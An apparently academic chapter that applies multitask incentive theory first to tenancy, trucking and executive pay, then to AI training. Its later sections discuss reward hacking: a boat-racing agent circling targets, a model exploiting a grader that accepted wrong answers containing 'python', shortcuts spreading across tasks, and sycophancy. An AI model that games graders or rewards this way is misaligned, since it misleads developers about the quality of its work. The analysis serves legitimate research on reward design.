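Farming allows a simpler test, because researchers can compare how the same person treats land he owns and land he may lose. Jacoby and Mansuri (2002), in *Incomplete Contracts and Investment*, compared the use of farmyard manure this way in rural Pakistan, using a national survey of about 2,800 households that ended in 2001.

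Manure is an investment because it improves the soil for several seasons. In some Indian field trials, its effect on grain yields in later seasons averaged 50% to 63% of its effect in the first season. Chemical fertiliser, by contrast, works mostly in the season when the farmer applies it.

Landlords also find it hard to pay for manuring. The work is slow and costly to supervise, and a landlord cannot easily tell from the harvest how well a tenant did it, because the weather also affects the crop. Farmers almost never hired anyone to do it. Collecting and spreading manure made up 0.08% of paid days of farm work, compared with about 7% for weeding.

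Most tenancy contracts lasted a season or a year. After a tenant had improved the soil, the landlord could replace him or demand a higher rent, so the tenant could lose the return on his work even if he stayed. Economists call this danger hold-up.

Jacoby and Mansuri's main comparison uses 477 plots farmed by 185 households that each had both owned and leased land.

| Average use in the year | Owned plots | Leased plots |
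|---|---|---|
| Manure (kg per acre) | 1,388 | 714 |
| Share of plots that received any manure | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| Nitrogen fertiliser (kg per acre) | 43.1 | 41.9 |
| Phosphate fertiliser (kg per acre) | 17.1 | 16.4 |

Comparing plots within a household removes many alternative explanations, such as that tenants may be poorer than owners or own fewer animals, because the same family farmed both plots. On rented land, families skimped on the input whose benefits would arrive after the contract ended. Their use of chemical fertiliser was similar on both plots, which suggests that they did not simply take less trouble over rented land.

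Jacoby and Mansuri also tested whether the gap arises because landowners rent out their worst land, where manure may do less good. The gap remained after they allowed for each plot's location, soil, irrigation and estimated value. They then used the size of the owner's landholding to predict whether a plot was rented out, since people with a lot of land cannot farm it all themselves. This should remove the effect of hidden differences in quality, provided that large landowners' plots are not unusually good or bad in ways the survey missed. The estimated gap barely changed. Differences in crops accounted for only about 15% of it.

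Rent contracts help separate the effect of a short horizon from that of a weak incentive. A sharecropper gives the landlord part of the harvest, which gives him a reason to put less effort into everything. A tenant on a fixed rent keeps the whole harvest, so his incentive for this season's work is as strong as an owner's. But that incentive was not enough to protect the soil, because the fixed-rent plots received only 730 kg of manure per acre, about the same as the 702 kg on sharecropped plots. The published version of the study, *Land Tenancy and Non-Contractible Investment in Rural Pakistan* (Jacoby and Mansuri, 2008), reports that owner-farmed land received more investment even than plots where the tenant had paid all the rent in advance.

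Tenants also used more manure on plots they had farmed for longer, but no more chemical fertiliser. If a long tenancy indicates that the landlord usually renews contracts, this is what the two-period example predicts, because a better chance of staying works like a larger share of the credit. In a separate sample of 345 rented plots, the landlord's identity explained 74% of the variation in how long tenancies had lasted. Part of that is automatic, because there were fewer than three plots per landlord, but the figure still suggests that some landlords had a policy of keeping their tenants.

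The evidence on length of tenancy is weaker than that from comparing owned and leased plots, because tenants may both stay longer on good land and find it more worthwhile to manure. But when Jacoby and Mansuri left out their measures of land quality, the estimated effect of a long tenancy grew by only a little over 10%, which suggests that differences in quality explain little of the effect.

Farmers rarely buy manure and mostly collect it from their own animals, so a family with a limited supply may put it on its own land first. Some of the gap would then reflect where the family spread its manure, not how much it spread in total. This is still neglect of the rented land, but giving tenants ownership might partly move manure from one field to another.

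The loss was also modest. The draft estimates that turning a leased plot into an owned one would raise yields of the main crops by about 1% in the first year and 2% to 2.5% in total, before subtracting the cost of spreading the extra manure. Tenants may also neglect kinds of upkeep that the study did not measure.

### Trucks and on-board computers

A truck is an asset of the kind Proposition 2 describes, because its value depends on how the driver treats it. Driving at a steady, moderate speed reduces wear, but a driver may prefer to go fast, take a longer break and still arrive on time. In the 1980s, a trucking company usually had no way to find out how its drivers had driven.

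Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, studied what happened when American trucking companies began to install on-board computers, which record a truck's speed, acceleration and fuel use. A driver who owns his truck already has a reason to treat it well. The computer can give a company driver a reason too, by letting his employer see how he drives. In terms of the two-period example, ownership closes the credit gap and the computer closes the measurement gap. If ownership and computers are substitutes, fewer drivers should own their trucks once computers are available.

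The main drawback of driver ownership is the bargaining it can cause, rather than the risk that Holmström and Milgrom stress. Dispatchers try to find each truck a load for the return journey, and often find one only when the truck is already far from home. A driver who owns the truck can refuse the load and drive away, so the driver and dispatcher may waste time bargaining.

Baker and Hubbard used government surveys covering 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. The 1987 data fit their account. Drivers owned 21.1% of the trucks that generally worked more than 200 miles from base, compared with 11.8% of those that worked between 50 and 200 miles away. Longer trips give drivers more opportunity to speed and then rest. Ownership was also more common for trucks with specialised trailers, such as those for logs or livestock, because their drivers seldom have a return load to bargain over.

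Hardly any trucks had computers in 1987. By 1992, almost 35% of company-driven trucks on the longest routes had them, and the share of all trucks owned by their drivers had fallen from 14.6% to 10.1%. In 1992, a truck with a computer was about 11 percentage points more likely to have a company driver than a similar truck without one.

Cause and effect could be reversed in this last comparison. Companies need to monitor hired drivers more than drivers who own their trucks need to monitor themselves, so companies might have put computers in trucks they already owned. Baker and Hubbard therefore grouped trucks by state, cargo, trailer and distance, and looked at how each group changed between the two surveys. Driver ownership fell more in groups where more trucks gained computers, especially on long hauls. Trends that affected every kind of truck equally cannot explain this, although something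 else may have changed in the same groups at the same time.

Much of the overall decline in driver ownership must have had causes other than computers. Among trucks that worked within 50 miles of their base, only a few per cent had computers, but driver ownership fell by nearly half, from 8.4% to 4.5%, a larger proportional fall than on long hauls.

Besides monitoring drivers, some computers also transmit a truck's location and let dispatchers send messages, which makes it easier to find return loads. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard 2003), a companion study of whether shippers use their own trucks or hire a trucking firm, separated the computers' effect on drivers' incentives from their effect on the allocation of trucks. The two effects pushed ownership in opposite directions, so a change in who owns trucks reflects more than an improvement in drivers' behavior.

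Fuel use is a more direct sign of how people drive. Baker and Hubbard found that trucks with computers used less fuel per mile, and that the difference was larger for company drivers than for owner-drivers. We would expect this if owners were already driving carefully. But better fuel economy is an immediate benefit as well as a sign of less wear, and the surveys did not record the trucks' condition. The study therefore shows that monitoring can replace ownership more clearly than it shows how much damage careless driving did.

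### Shares that executives are about to sell

Companies pay many chief executives partly in shares and options that vest over several years. The executive cannot sell the shares or use the options until they vest. As the vesting date approaches, the executive has more reason to care about the current share price. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) examined whether companies invest less in the quarters when more of the chief executive's equity vests.

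The study used vesting dates because actual share sales would be misleading. An executive who learns that the company's prospects are poor may sell shares and also cut investment, without the first causing the second. Vesting dates mostly depend on grants that the board made years earlier, so they should not be affected by this quarter's news. The executive also knows them in advance and can plan around them.

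In quarters when vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation, executives sold about $140,000 more in shares, or 16% of the average amount. In those quarters, growth in spending on research and physical capital was lower by an annualised 0.2% of the company's total assets, which Edmans and colleagues describe as 11% of the average rate of investment. For a company with $10 billion in assets, 0.2% would be about $20 million a year.

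This does not prove that executives gave up good investments. Edmans and colleagues consider two other explanations:

- Executives may normally invest too much, perhaps because they enjoy running a larger company. Concern for the share price would then cut waste. But costs relative to sales did not improve, and neither did sales growth, so the cuts do not seem to have been part of a wider drive for efficiency.
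- Boards may arrange for shares to vest when they expect good investment opportunities to run out. They would have to predict this to the quarter, several years ahead. The results also held when the analysis included only grants at least two years old.

Other findings fit the idea that executives were trying to raise the share price. In the same quarters, companies were more likely to issue favourable earnings guidance, and analysts raised their forecasts. Executives tended to sell shares shortly after favourable guidance. The link between vesting and investment was generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders, who have a reason to look beyond current earnings. It was also generally weaker under younger executives, whose careers would suffer for longer from a bad decision.

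If an executive's share sales in a quarter averaged around $900,000, even a 5% rise in the share price would earn the executive only about $45,000. That seems a small reward for damaging a large company. But a few executives may have much more at stake than the average, and some may see little harm in delaying a project by a quarter. Edmans and colleagues cite a survey in which 78% of executives admitted they would make a trade-off of this kind, sacrificing long-term value to meet earnings targets.

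The study also tests only part of Stein's theory. Company accounts report spending on research and equipment, but Stein expected managers to cut investment that accounts do not show. He thought spending on plant and equipment was among the least likely to suffer. If executives cut even visible investment before selling, they may cut hidden investment more, but these data cannot show that. Investors who see a cut may also mistake it for a sign of efficiency, which would be a different mechanism from that in Stein's 1989 model.

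In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, Ladika and Sautner studied companies that brought forward the dates on which executives' options vested in response to a new accounting rule. Investment at those companies fell. Because the rule came from outside the companies, falling investment opportunities are a less likely explanation. The result doesn't show whether the lost investment would have been worthwhile.

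Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, acknowledges that the earlier vesting study could not settle this. Its sample covered only 2006 to 2011, and a company's later share returns depend on many decisions besides investment. Evidence on increases in long-term pay is more informative about harm. According to Edmans and colleagues, Flammer and Bansal compared shareholder proposals to give executives more long-term pay that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. Long-run performance improved where the proposals passed.

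## Does the model describe the training of AI systems?

Multitask theory explains fairly well how a training reward can misdirect an AI model's effort, but its account of pay and risk mostly does not apply to training. The table lists the closest counterpart in training for each part of the theory.

| Part of the theory | Counterpart in training | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The developer | Good |
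| Agent | The AI model during training | Good for behaviour, doubtful for motives |
| Performance measure | The grader's score | Good |
| Effort | Steps and tokens in each attempt, and the total amount of training | Good when the limits bind |
| Pay | Reward | Loose |
| Incentive strength | The weight on one quality relative to others, and how far training can move the AI model from its earlier behaviour | Loose |
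| Compensation for risk | None | Missing |

Suppose a coding system can take at most 100 steps on a task and needs 95 of them to make the tests pass. If it spends 20 steps tidying the code, it will run out of steps before the tests pass, so tidying competes with passing the tests. If passing took only 60 steps, the system could tidy the code without lowering its score. Similarly, Safelite's installers could fit more windscreens by cutting idle time.

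Incentive strength is harder to match. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, gives the formula for a common training method, which subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the spread of the scores. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore changes almost nothing, whereas a tenfold rise in commission would strengthen a salesperson's incentive. To weaken the incentive under this method, a developer has to change the relative weights, train for less time or penalise the AI model more for departing from its earlier behaviour.

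### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what the parties should do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such contracts with the rewards that developers write for AI systems. People leave gaps in contracts because they cannot foresee everything, because drafting is costly, and because courts cannot verify some of what the parties care about. Developers leave gaps in rewards for similar reasons, and sometimes because nobody knows how to turn a goal into a signal that a system can learn from.

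Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a system that OpenAI rewarded for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such gaps between the reward and what the designers wanted routine and largely unavoidable. They therefore recommend looking for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

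They also apply Holmström and Milgrom's argument directly. A developer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two: fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. A developer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward it for accommodating other drivers. It may then be best to weaken the reward for speed, or even to leave something easy to measure out of the reward.

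A weak reward, like a fixed wage, is useful only if the agent does some of the unrewarded work anyway. A system that learns to race boats only from points would learn nothing useful without them. A language model has already learned a great deal from text before a developer starts rewarding it, and this may include habits of care that no grader scores. This makes it more like the teacher who teaches some reasoning without being rewarded for it, and a strong reward could displace those habits.

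Contracts with people also contain unwritten terms. Suppose an employer pays a mover for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The mover will walk around it, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes the related point that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents cannot.

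Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on the norms and institutions that fill the gaps in human contracts. Current language models surely know that people dislike broken vases, but training could still make them less careful if the score depends only on moving the boxes.

### What happens if the reward never changes?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a system that keeps optimising the same incomplete reward. In their example, a content platform cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. They represent users' limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of these four quantities at 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement.

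Suppose the platform starts with 1 unit of each rewarded quality and 7 of each unrewarded one.

| Stage | Each rewarded quality | Each unrewarded quality | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the platform gains by trading diversity for revenue, because it has plenty of diversity and little revenue. Past the midpoint, the diversity it loses is worth more than the revenue it adds, but the reward keeps rising. Someone who stopped the system halfway would think the reward was excellent.

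Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every unrewarded quality ends at the lowest level it can reach. Their system attaches no value of its own to these qualities, so it resembles the home builder who abandons everything except punctuality. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it impossible or undesirable, and if at least one unrewarded quality can fall far enough. The loss in the table is limited because no quality there can fall below zero.

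Experiments have found a similar rise and fall in language models. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), Gao and others found that once training had moved an AI model beyond a certain distance from its starting behaviour, the quality of its answers fell while the reward kept rising. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that competition for effort made the answers worse. The AI model may instead have found answers that the grader overrated.

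The rise and fall suggests that stopping early may help. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a highly capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, while one with suitably limited capabilities produces something valuable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a developer can also keep gaining by redirecting the reward towards whichever qualities currently matter most, if the updates are frequent relative to how fast the system changes the world. This remedy seems less promising for investment, since the developer may notice the neglect only after several updates.

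### How reward differs from pay

A worker changes her behaviour because she expects a bonus, but training can change an AI model's behaviour without the model expecting or wanting anything. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, argues that reward typically works by strengthening whatever produced it. Rewarding a system for picking up trash, for example, strengthens its tendencies to recognise trash, seek it and put it away. On this view, the trained system does not primarily value the reward itself. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, cites a reply by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of training algorithms.

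The multitask argument can be right whatever motivates an AI model. Wang and Huang assume only that an agent divides its effort as if it were maximising an objective, and economists often make the same assumption about people. But if reward mainly strengthens past behaviour, training should differ from employment in at least two ways. Ending a bonus can change a worker's behaviour straight away, as when exam attendance in Kenya returned to normal after the prizes stopped. An AI model's habits stay in its weights until further training changes them, even if the rewards stop. A worker can also exploit a loophole as soon as someone tells her about it, whereas reward can strengthen a trick only if the AI model already tries it occasionally.

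Another difference is that an AI model has no wage to accept or refuse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that machines do not bargain over their rewards as people bargain over contracts. In the employment model, part of the case for a weak incentive is that the employer has to make up for the agent's extra effort and risk. A developer who has no such costs to cover gains from a stronger reward as long as

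B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ > 0

The numerator of Holmström and Milgrom's formula is the value of the scored work minus the value of the unscored work it displaces. In the first teacher example it was zero, and the fixed wage was best only because it spared the teacher some effort. A developer has no such effort to spare, so with a numerator of zero they would be indifferent between rewarding the scored work and not rewarding it. Developers do pay for computation, but the case for a weak reward depends much more on displacement in AI training than in employment.

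Many training methods penalise an AI model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and this penalty acts somewhat like the agent's cost of effort. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty can make it a mistake to set the reward equal to what the user values. In the paper's example, an AI model initially gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developer uses these values as rewards, with a moderate penalty, the model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time and the average value is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the neutral share rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

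The developer benefits from exaggerating the reward here because it wants to overcome the penalty and does not have to compensate anyone for it. But the penalty helps keep the AI model from drifting into incoherent answers that happen to score well, so Wang, Lin and their colleagues also limit how large the reward can be.

### Noise and distortion in the grader

An AI model has no income at risk, but noise in the grader still slows learning. Suppose the grader randomly passes a share p of bad answers and fails a share q of good ones. The average difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one then shrinks from 1 to 1 − p − q. If both shares are 40%, only a fifth of the difference remains.

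Some AI models can learn even from a signal this weak. In one study that Gupta and Joshi report, an AI model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the developers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. Another AI model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, found that adjusting the rewards for the grader's error rates improved training.

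Errors that the AI model can learn to trigger can do much more harm than random errors. In an experiment with arithmetic tasks, the grader accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python", and the AI model solved 0.6% of the tasks, compared with 85.6% with an accurate grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the AI model did not learn to exploit it. In multitask theory, random errors are noise, and errors that the AI model can trigger are a form of distortion. Gibbons's conclusion that alignment matters more than noise seems to hold for training too, although for a different reason.

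An AI system can also behave as though it had an attitude to risk, even if it neither likes nor dislikes risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an assistant whose user may leave if dissatisfied. Nothing that happens after the user leaves counts for the assistant, but a harmful answer may still hurt the user. This short horizon gives the assistant less reason than the user to avoid such an answer.

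### Copying, inspecting and generalising

A developer can also do things that no employer can. For example, she can copy an AI model, then train the original with one reward and the copy with another. This would show how strongly the scored and unscored work compete, which a school cannot learn from its test scores. She still needs some way to judge the unscored work, but could pay experts to examine a small sample instead of scoring every attempt. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also notes that software may allow better monitoring than is possible between people.

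Copies of an AI model can also work at the same time. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) study a designer who gives copies of one model different rewards, along with a computation budget that plays the part of effort. To compile a list of references, the designer might ask each copy to cover a different topic and then merge the lists. They prove that, under certain conditions, combining copies can produce results that no single copy would produce under any reward in their model. Using several copies eases the competition between tasks for one agent's time. But if nobody can tell good work on a task from bad, giving the task its own copy does not provide a reward for doing it well.

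Training an AI model on one task may also make it better at others, because it uses the same weights for all of them. A model that learns to find bugs may become better at explaining code, even if no grader scores its explanations. The tasks would then be complements, like reading and reasoning in the school where a strong bonus improved both.

Shortcuts can spread between tasks in the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that an AI model that learns to exploit one grader may do the same on other tasks. The theory can't predict whether a reward will spread skill or shortcuts, so this has to be tested by experiment.

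### Is underinvestment in unscored qualities inevitable?

Wang and Huang argue that it is. They claim that any AI system that a developer optimises against a limited evaluation will put too little effort into the qualities it leaves out, whatever the training method. They start from five axioms:

- The output has at least two qualities that matter, such as accuracy and clarity.
- The evaluation covers fewer qualities than matter.
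- The agent's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide.
- When an agent can combine tools, new qualities arise from pairs of tools as well as from each tool. An agent may use a search engine and a spreadsheet correctly, for example, but copy the wrong search result into the spreadsheet.

The main result needs only the first four. Each quality has a true weight w, which is its value to the developer, and each scored quality also has a reward weight r. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's aims, which the agent has partly absorbed. The agent acts as if the qualities had these weights:

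scored quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unscored quality: (1 − λ)w

Wang and Huang model an AI system that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities to get the highest weighted total, with diminishing returns to effort on each. They prove that every unscored quality gets no more effort than it would in the ideal division, and strictly less when both the system's division and the ideal one give some effort to every quality. The total value to the developer is also lower than it could be.

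In the proof, the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true weight is 1 − λ for every unscored quality and higher for every scored one. If an unscored quality still got its ideal amount of effort, every other unscored quality would too, and every scored one would get more than its ideal amount. The total would exceed the effort available, so the unscored qualities must get less than their ideal amounts.

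This reasoning is sound given the assumptions, and the conclusion is essentially Holmström and Milgrom's. The term (1 − λ)w plays the same role as the teacher's satisfaction from teaching reasoning. But the proposition does not give the size of the loss. Suppose two qualities both have a true weight of 1, and the developer scores only the first, with a reward weight of 0.9. Suppose also that quality rises with the square root of effort, so the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

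If λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 0.95 and 0.5. The first quality gets 78% of the effort and the second, unscored quality gets 22%, instead of 50% each, but the developer loses only about 4.5% of the attainable value. If λ is 0.9, the unscored quality gets about 1% of the effort and the developer loses 22% of the attainable value. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they don't estimate it for any system.

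### Three weak points

Wang and Huang then propose a distortion index, a quality's effective weight divided by its true weight. They say a developer can compute it before releasing a system to predict which qualities will suffer. According to their corollary, a scored quality gets too little effort if its reward weight is below its true weight. The example just given contradicts this, because the first quality has a reward weight of 0.9 and a true weight of 1 but gets 78% of the effort when it should get 50%.

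The corollary fails because total effort is fixed, so only relative weights matter. A slightly underweighted quality still gains effort if the others are not rewarded. Wang and Huang make the right comparison when they discuss sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They attribute it to a reward that overweights pleasing the user relative to being accurate.

They also claim that a quality with a higher index gets more effort than one with a lower index, but that holds only if the two have the same true weight. Suppose the true weights are 1 and 3, the developer scores only the first quality, with a reward weight of 1, and λ is again 0.5. The index is 1 for the first quality and 0.5 for the second, but the first gets only 31% of the effort. The index is still correctly lower for the neglected quality, the second, which gets 69% of the effort but should get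 90%. The index can therefore help a developer find neglected qualities, but it does not predict how much effort each quality will receive.

The third weak point concerns graders that give a single overall score. Wang and Huang count such a score as covering one dimension, however many qualities the grader considers, and argue that it leaves the others uncontrolled. But in their own model, the developer's value is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. If the score weighted every quality as the developer does, r would equal w for every quality, and the agent would divide its effort perfectly, as it does in Gibbons's version of the theory when the two arrows point the same way.

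A grader will probably get some of the weights wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this misweighting and gives the example of a traffic system that should reduce both commuting time and the acceleration that adds to carbon emissions. A reward that includes both aims can still give one too much weight. Misweighting is a milder problem than leaving out an aim, and a developer who notices it can adjust the weights.

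### More tools, and what the theory leaves out

Wang and Huang use their fifth axiom to argue that evaluation falls further behind as agents gain tools. If each tool adds one quality to check and half of all pairs of tools add another, 10 tools give about 33 qualities and 100 tools give 2,575. A developer who can check three qualities per tool would cover 92% of them with 10 tools and 12% with 100.

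They conclude that the distortion must keep growing, but this does not follow from their model. Suppose all true weights are equal, the reward weight on each scored quality equals its true weight, and λ is 0.5. With square-root returns, the developer loses 5.7% of the attainable value when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities and only 0.5% when it covers 1%. The loss approaches zero as coverage does, because the reward then barely diverts the agent from the aims it has absorbed. The loss could grow if the reward put more and more weight on the few qualities it still covered.

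An agent in this model divides its effort ideally when it has no score. This resembles the fixed-wage case, but the model makes rewards look worse than they are. Holmström and Milgrom's teacher works harder for a bonus, whereas Wang and Huang's agent has a fixed amount of effort and fixed skill, so a reward can only redirect its effort. The model therefore leaves out the main reason developers train AI models, which is to make them better at the work.

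The model also assumes that skills compete, since effort on one quality is unavailable for another. Wang and Huang acknowledge that reasoning carefully might improve both accuracy and coherence, but they say that such links reduce the neglect of unscored qualities without removing it. Even if an unscored quality stays below its ideal level, training on the scored ones could leave it better than before.

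Wang and Huang predict that giving the same AI model more tools will make it worse on qualities that the evaluation omits. They report no experiments, but they point out that AI agents are unusually good subjects for testing this, because researchers can control the agents' budgets and rewards and repeat their behaviour exactly.

Their model also has only one period, and they leave learning over time to future work. All effort produces quality immediately, so the agent cannot spend effort now to do better later. An unscored quality could loosely represent investment, but the model does not specify when its benefits arrive or who gets credit for them. The factory worker's machine is still there the next day, whereas resetting the task between episodes can erase anything useful the AI model built.

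## Do training rewards leave exploration out?

Training rewards leave exploration out when its benefits arrive after the scored period. If an AI model discovers something that helps it within the same scored attempt, the higher score rewards the discovery even though nobody measures exploration itself. A developer can therefore encourage exploration by scoring several attempts together. In most experiments so far, this improved later attempts but sometimes made the first one worse.

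### Two doors

Suppose an agent opens one of two doors on each attempt. The safe door always gives a reward of 5. There is a 0.3 probability that the unknown door always gives 10; otherwise, it always gives 0. The agent can find out which by opening it once.

Opening the unknown door gives 3 on average, 2 less than the safe door. But the agent can then stick with whichever door is better, which gives an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 on each later attempt, 1.5 more than the safe door. The table compares the two strategies.

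| Attempts that count | Always the safe door | Unknown door first, then the better door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| 4 | 20 | 22.5 |

Exploring is worthwhile only if the agent's score covers at least three attempts. If it covers only one or two, the agent does best to leave the unknown door shut, just as the worker in the two-period example neglects her machine when only first-period output counts.

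Training also involves some exploration, because the AI model varies its attempts at random. If every task had the same two doors, the model would occasionally open the unknown one during training, and its weights would shift to favour whichever door gave more reward. This doesn't help when the doors differ from task to task, because the model has to find out each time which door is better. The unknown door gives an average reward of only 3, so training on single attempts teaches the model to avoid it.

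### What sets the horizon?

The horizon in reinforcement learning depends on where the scored period ends and on how much the developer discounts later rewards. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. With γ at 0.95, a reward 10 steps away counts for 60% of its value, and one 50 steps away counts for 8%.

In the door example, exploring costs 2 now and gains 1.5 on every later attempt. If the attempts go on forever and γ applies to each one, exploring is worthwhile when

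1.5γ/(1 − γ) > 2

which means that γ must be above about 0.57. If only three attempts count, γ must be above about 0.76. A developer can therefore score three attempts together and still discourage exploration by discounting too heavily.

When each episode has its own score, nothing that happens after the episode counts toward that score, even with no discounting. But an episode can be long enough to include a lot of exploration and its benefits. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for training search agents, which are language models that look things up before answering a question. The agent writes a query, reads the results and decides what to search for next, up to a limit. It then gives an answer, which scores 1 if correct and 0 otherwise.

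The searches earn no direct reward, but a good search makes a correct answer more likely. Some questions need facts from more than one document, so the second search depends on what the first one found. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) tested Search-R1, a system that learns to search from feedback on its answers, on HotpotQA, a set of such questions. Search-R1 answered 9.8% correctly with one turn of search and 32.4% with two. A reward for correct answers therefore gives the agent a strong incentive to search for at least a second turn.

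But this kind of credit is imprecise. If an agent makes five searches and answers correctly, a simple training method strengthens all five, including any that found nothing useful. If the agent finds the right document but misreads it, the method discourages the good search along with the bad reading. With enough attempts these errors should average out, but learning may be slow.

### Rewards for intermediate progress

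An agent that almost never completes a task learns very little from a reward for completing it. Developers therefore often add rewards for progress along the way, a practice researchers call reward shaping. These rewards can speed up learning, but they can also change what the agent learns to do.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that must reach a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To help it learn, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. It can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. In a similar case in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded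 a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell's solution was to reward changes in position instead of particular moves. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. For example, the potential could rise by 3 with each step closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the additional reward

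F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the bicycle gains 3 points when it moves forward and loses them when it moves back. Going around in a circle earns no extra reward, because the bicycle ends where it started.

The additional rewards over a whole episode mostly cancel. With γ equal to 1 and three moves, they add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

With discounting, the added rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T moves. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The added rewards therefore change the expected total of every policy, or rule for choosing actions, by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, even if the designer's estimates of progress are poor.

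*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the final potential matters in episodes of finite length. Suppose completing a task earns 10 and the potential rises from 0 to 10 with progress. One policy always gets 80% of the way and stops. Another completes the task 30% of the time and otherwise makes no progress. If the agent keeps its potential when the episode ends, stopping at 80% earns 8, while trying to finish earns 0.3 × (10 + 10) = 6 on average. If the potential returns to zero at the end, the totals are 0 and 3, so the agent again earns more by trying to finish.

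Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another way to understand the result. Many learning methods keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each action. For these methods, Wiewiora proves that adding a potential-based reward leads to the same updates as starting with estimates based on the potential. The reward in effect gives the agent a better first guess, which later experience can correct.

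Other progress rewards do not have this guarantee. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat-racing system from the previous section scored about 20% more than human players on average by circling a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. DeepMind (2020) uses the race as an example of a shaping reward that changes the best policy because it is not potential-based. If the reward had been based on a potential that depended only on the boat's position, each lap of the lagoon would have earned nothing.

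Language models now write some of these rewards. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes a function that measures progress on each part of a task, and the training procedure uses the combined measure as a potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that two earlier systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, use more general rewards, so a mistake by the language model can change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports that even a bonus the agent can earn only once may change the best policy. Bonuses for every step are riskier, because the agent may put off finishing to collect more of them.

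The guarantee also limits what potential-based rewards can do for exploration. If the score covers one attempt, the best policy is to open the safe door, whatever potential the designer chooses. These rewards can help an agent learn to explore when exploring already raises the score within the episode, but they cannot make it explore for the sake of later episodes.

To achieve that without lengthening the horizon, the designer has to deliberately change which policy is best. A bonus of 3 for opening the unknown door would make it worth 6 the first time, and an agent that remembered finding it empty would then return to the safe door. A bonus of 6 would be too large, because the agent would keep opening the empty door. Even the smaller bonus would be wasted if the agent never saw the same doors again. The designer therefore needs a good estimate of the exploration's value, or an overseer who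 can judge whether each step is worth taking.

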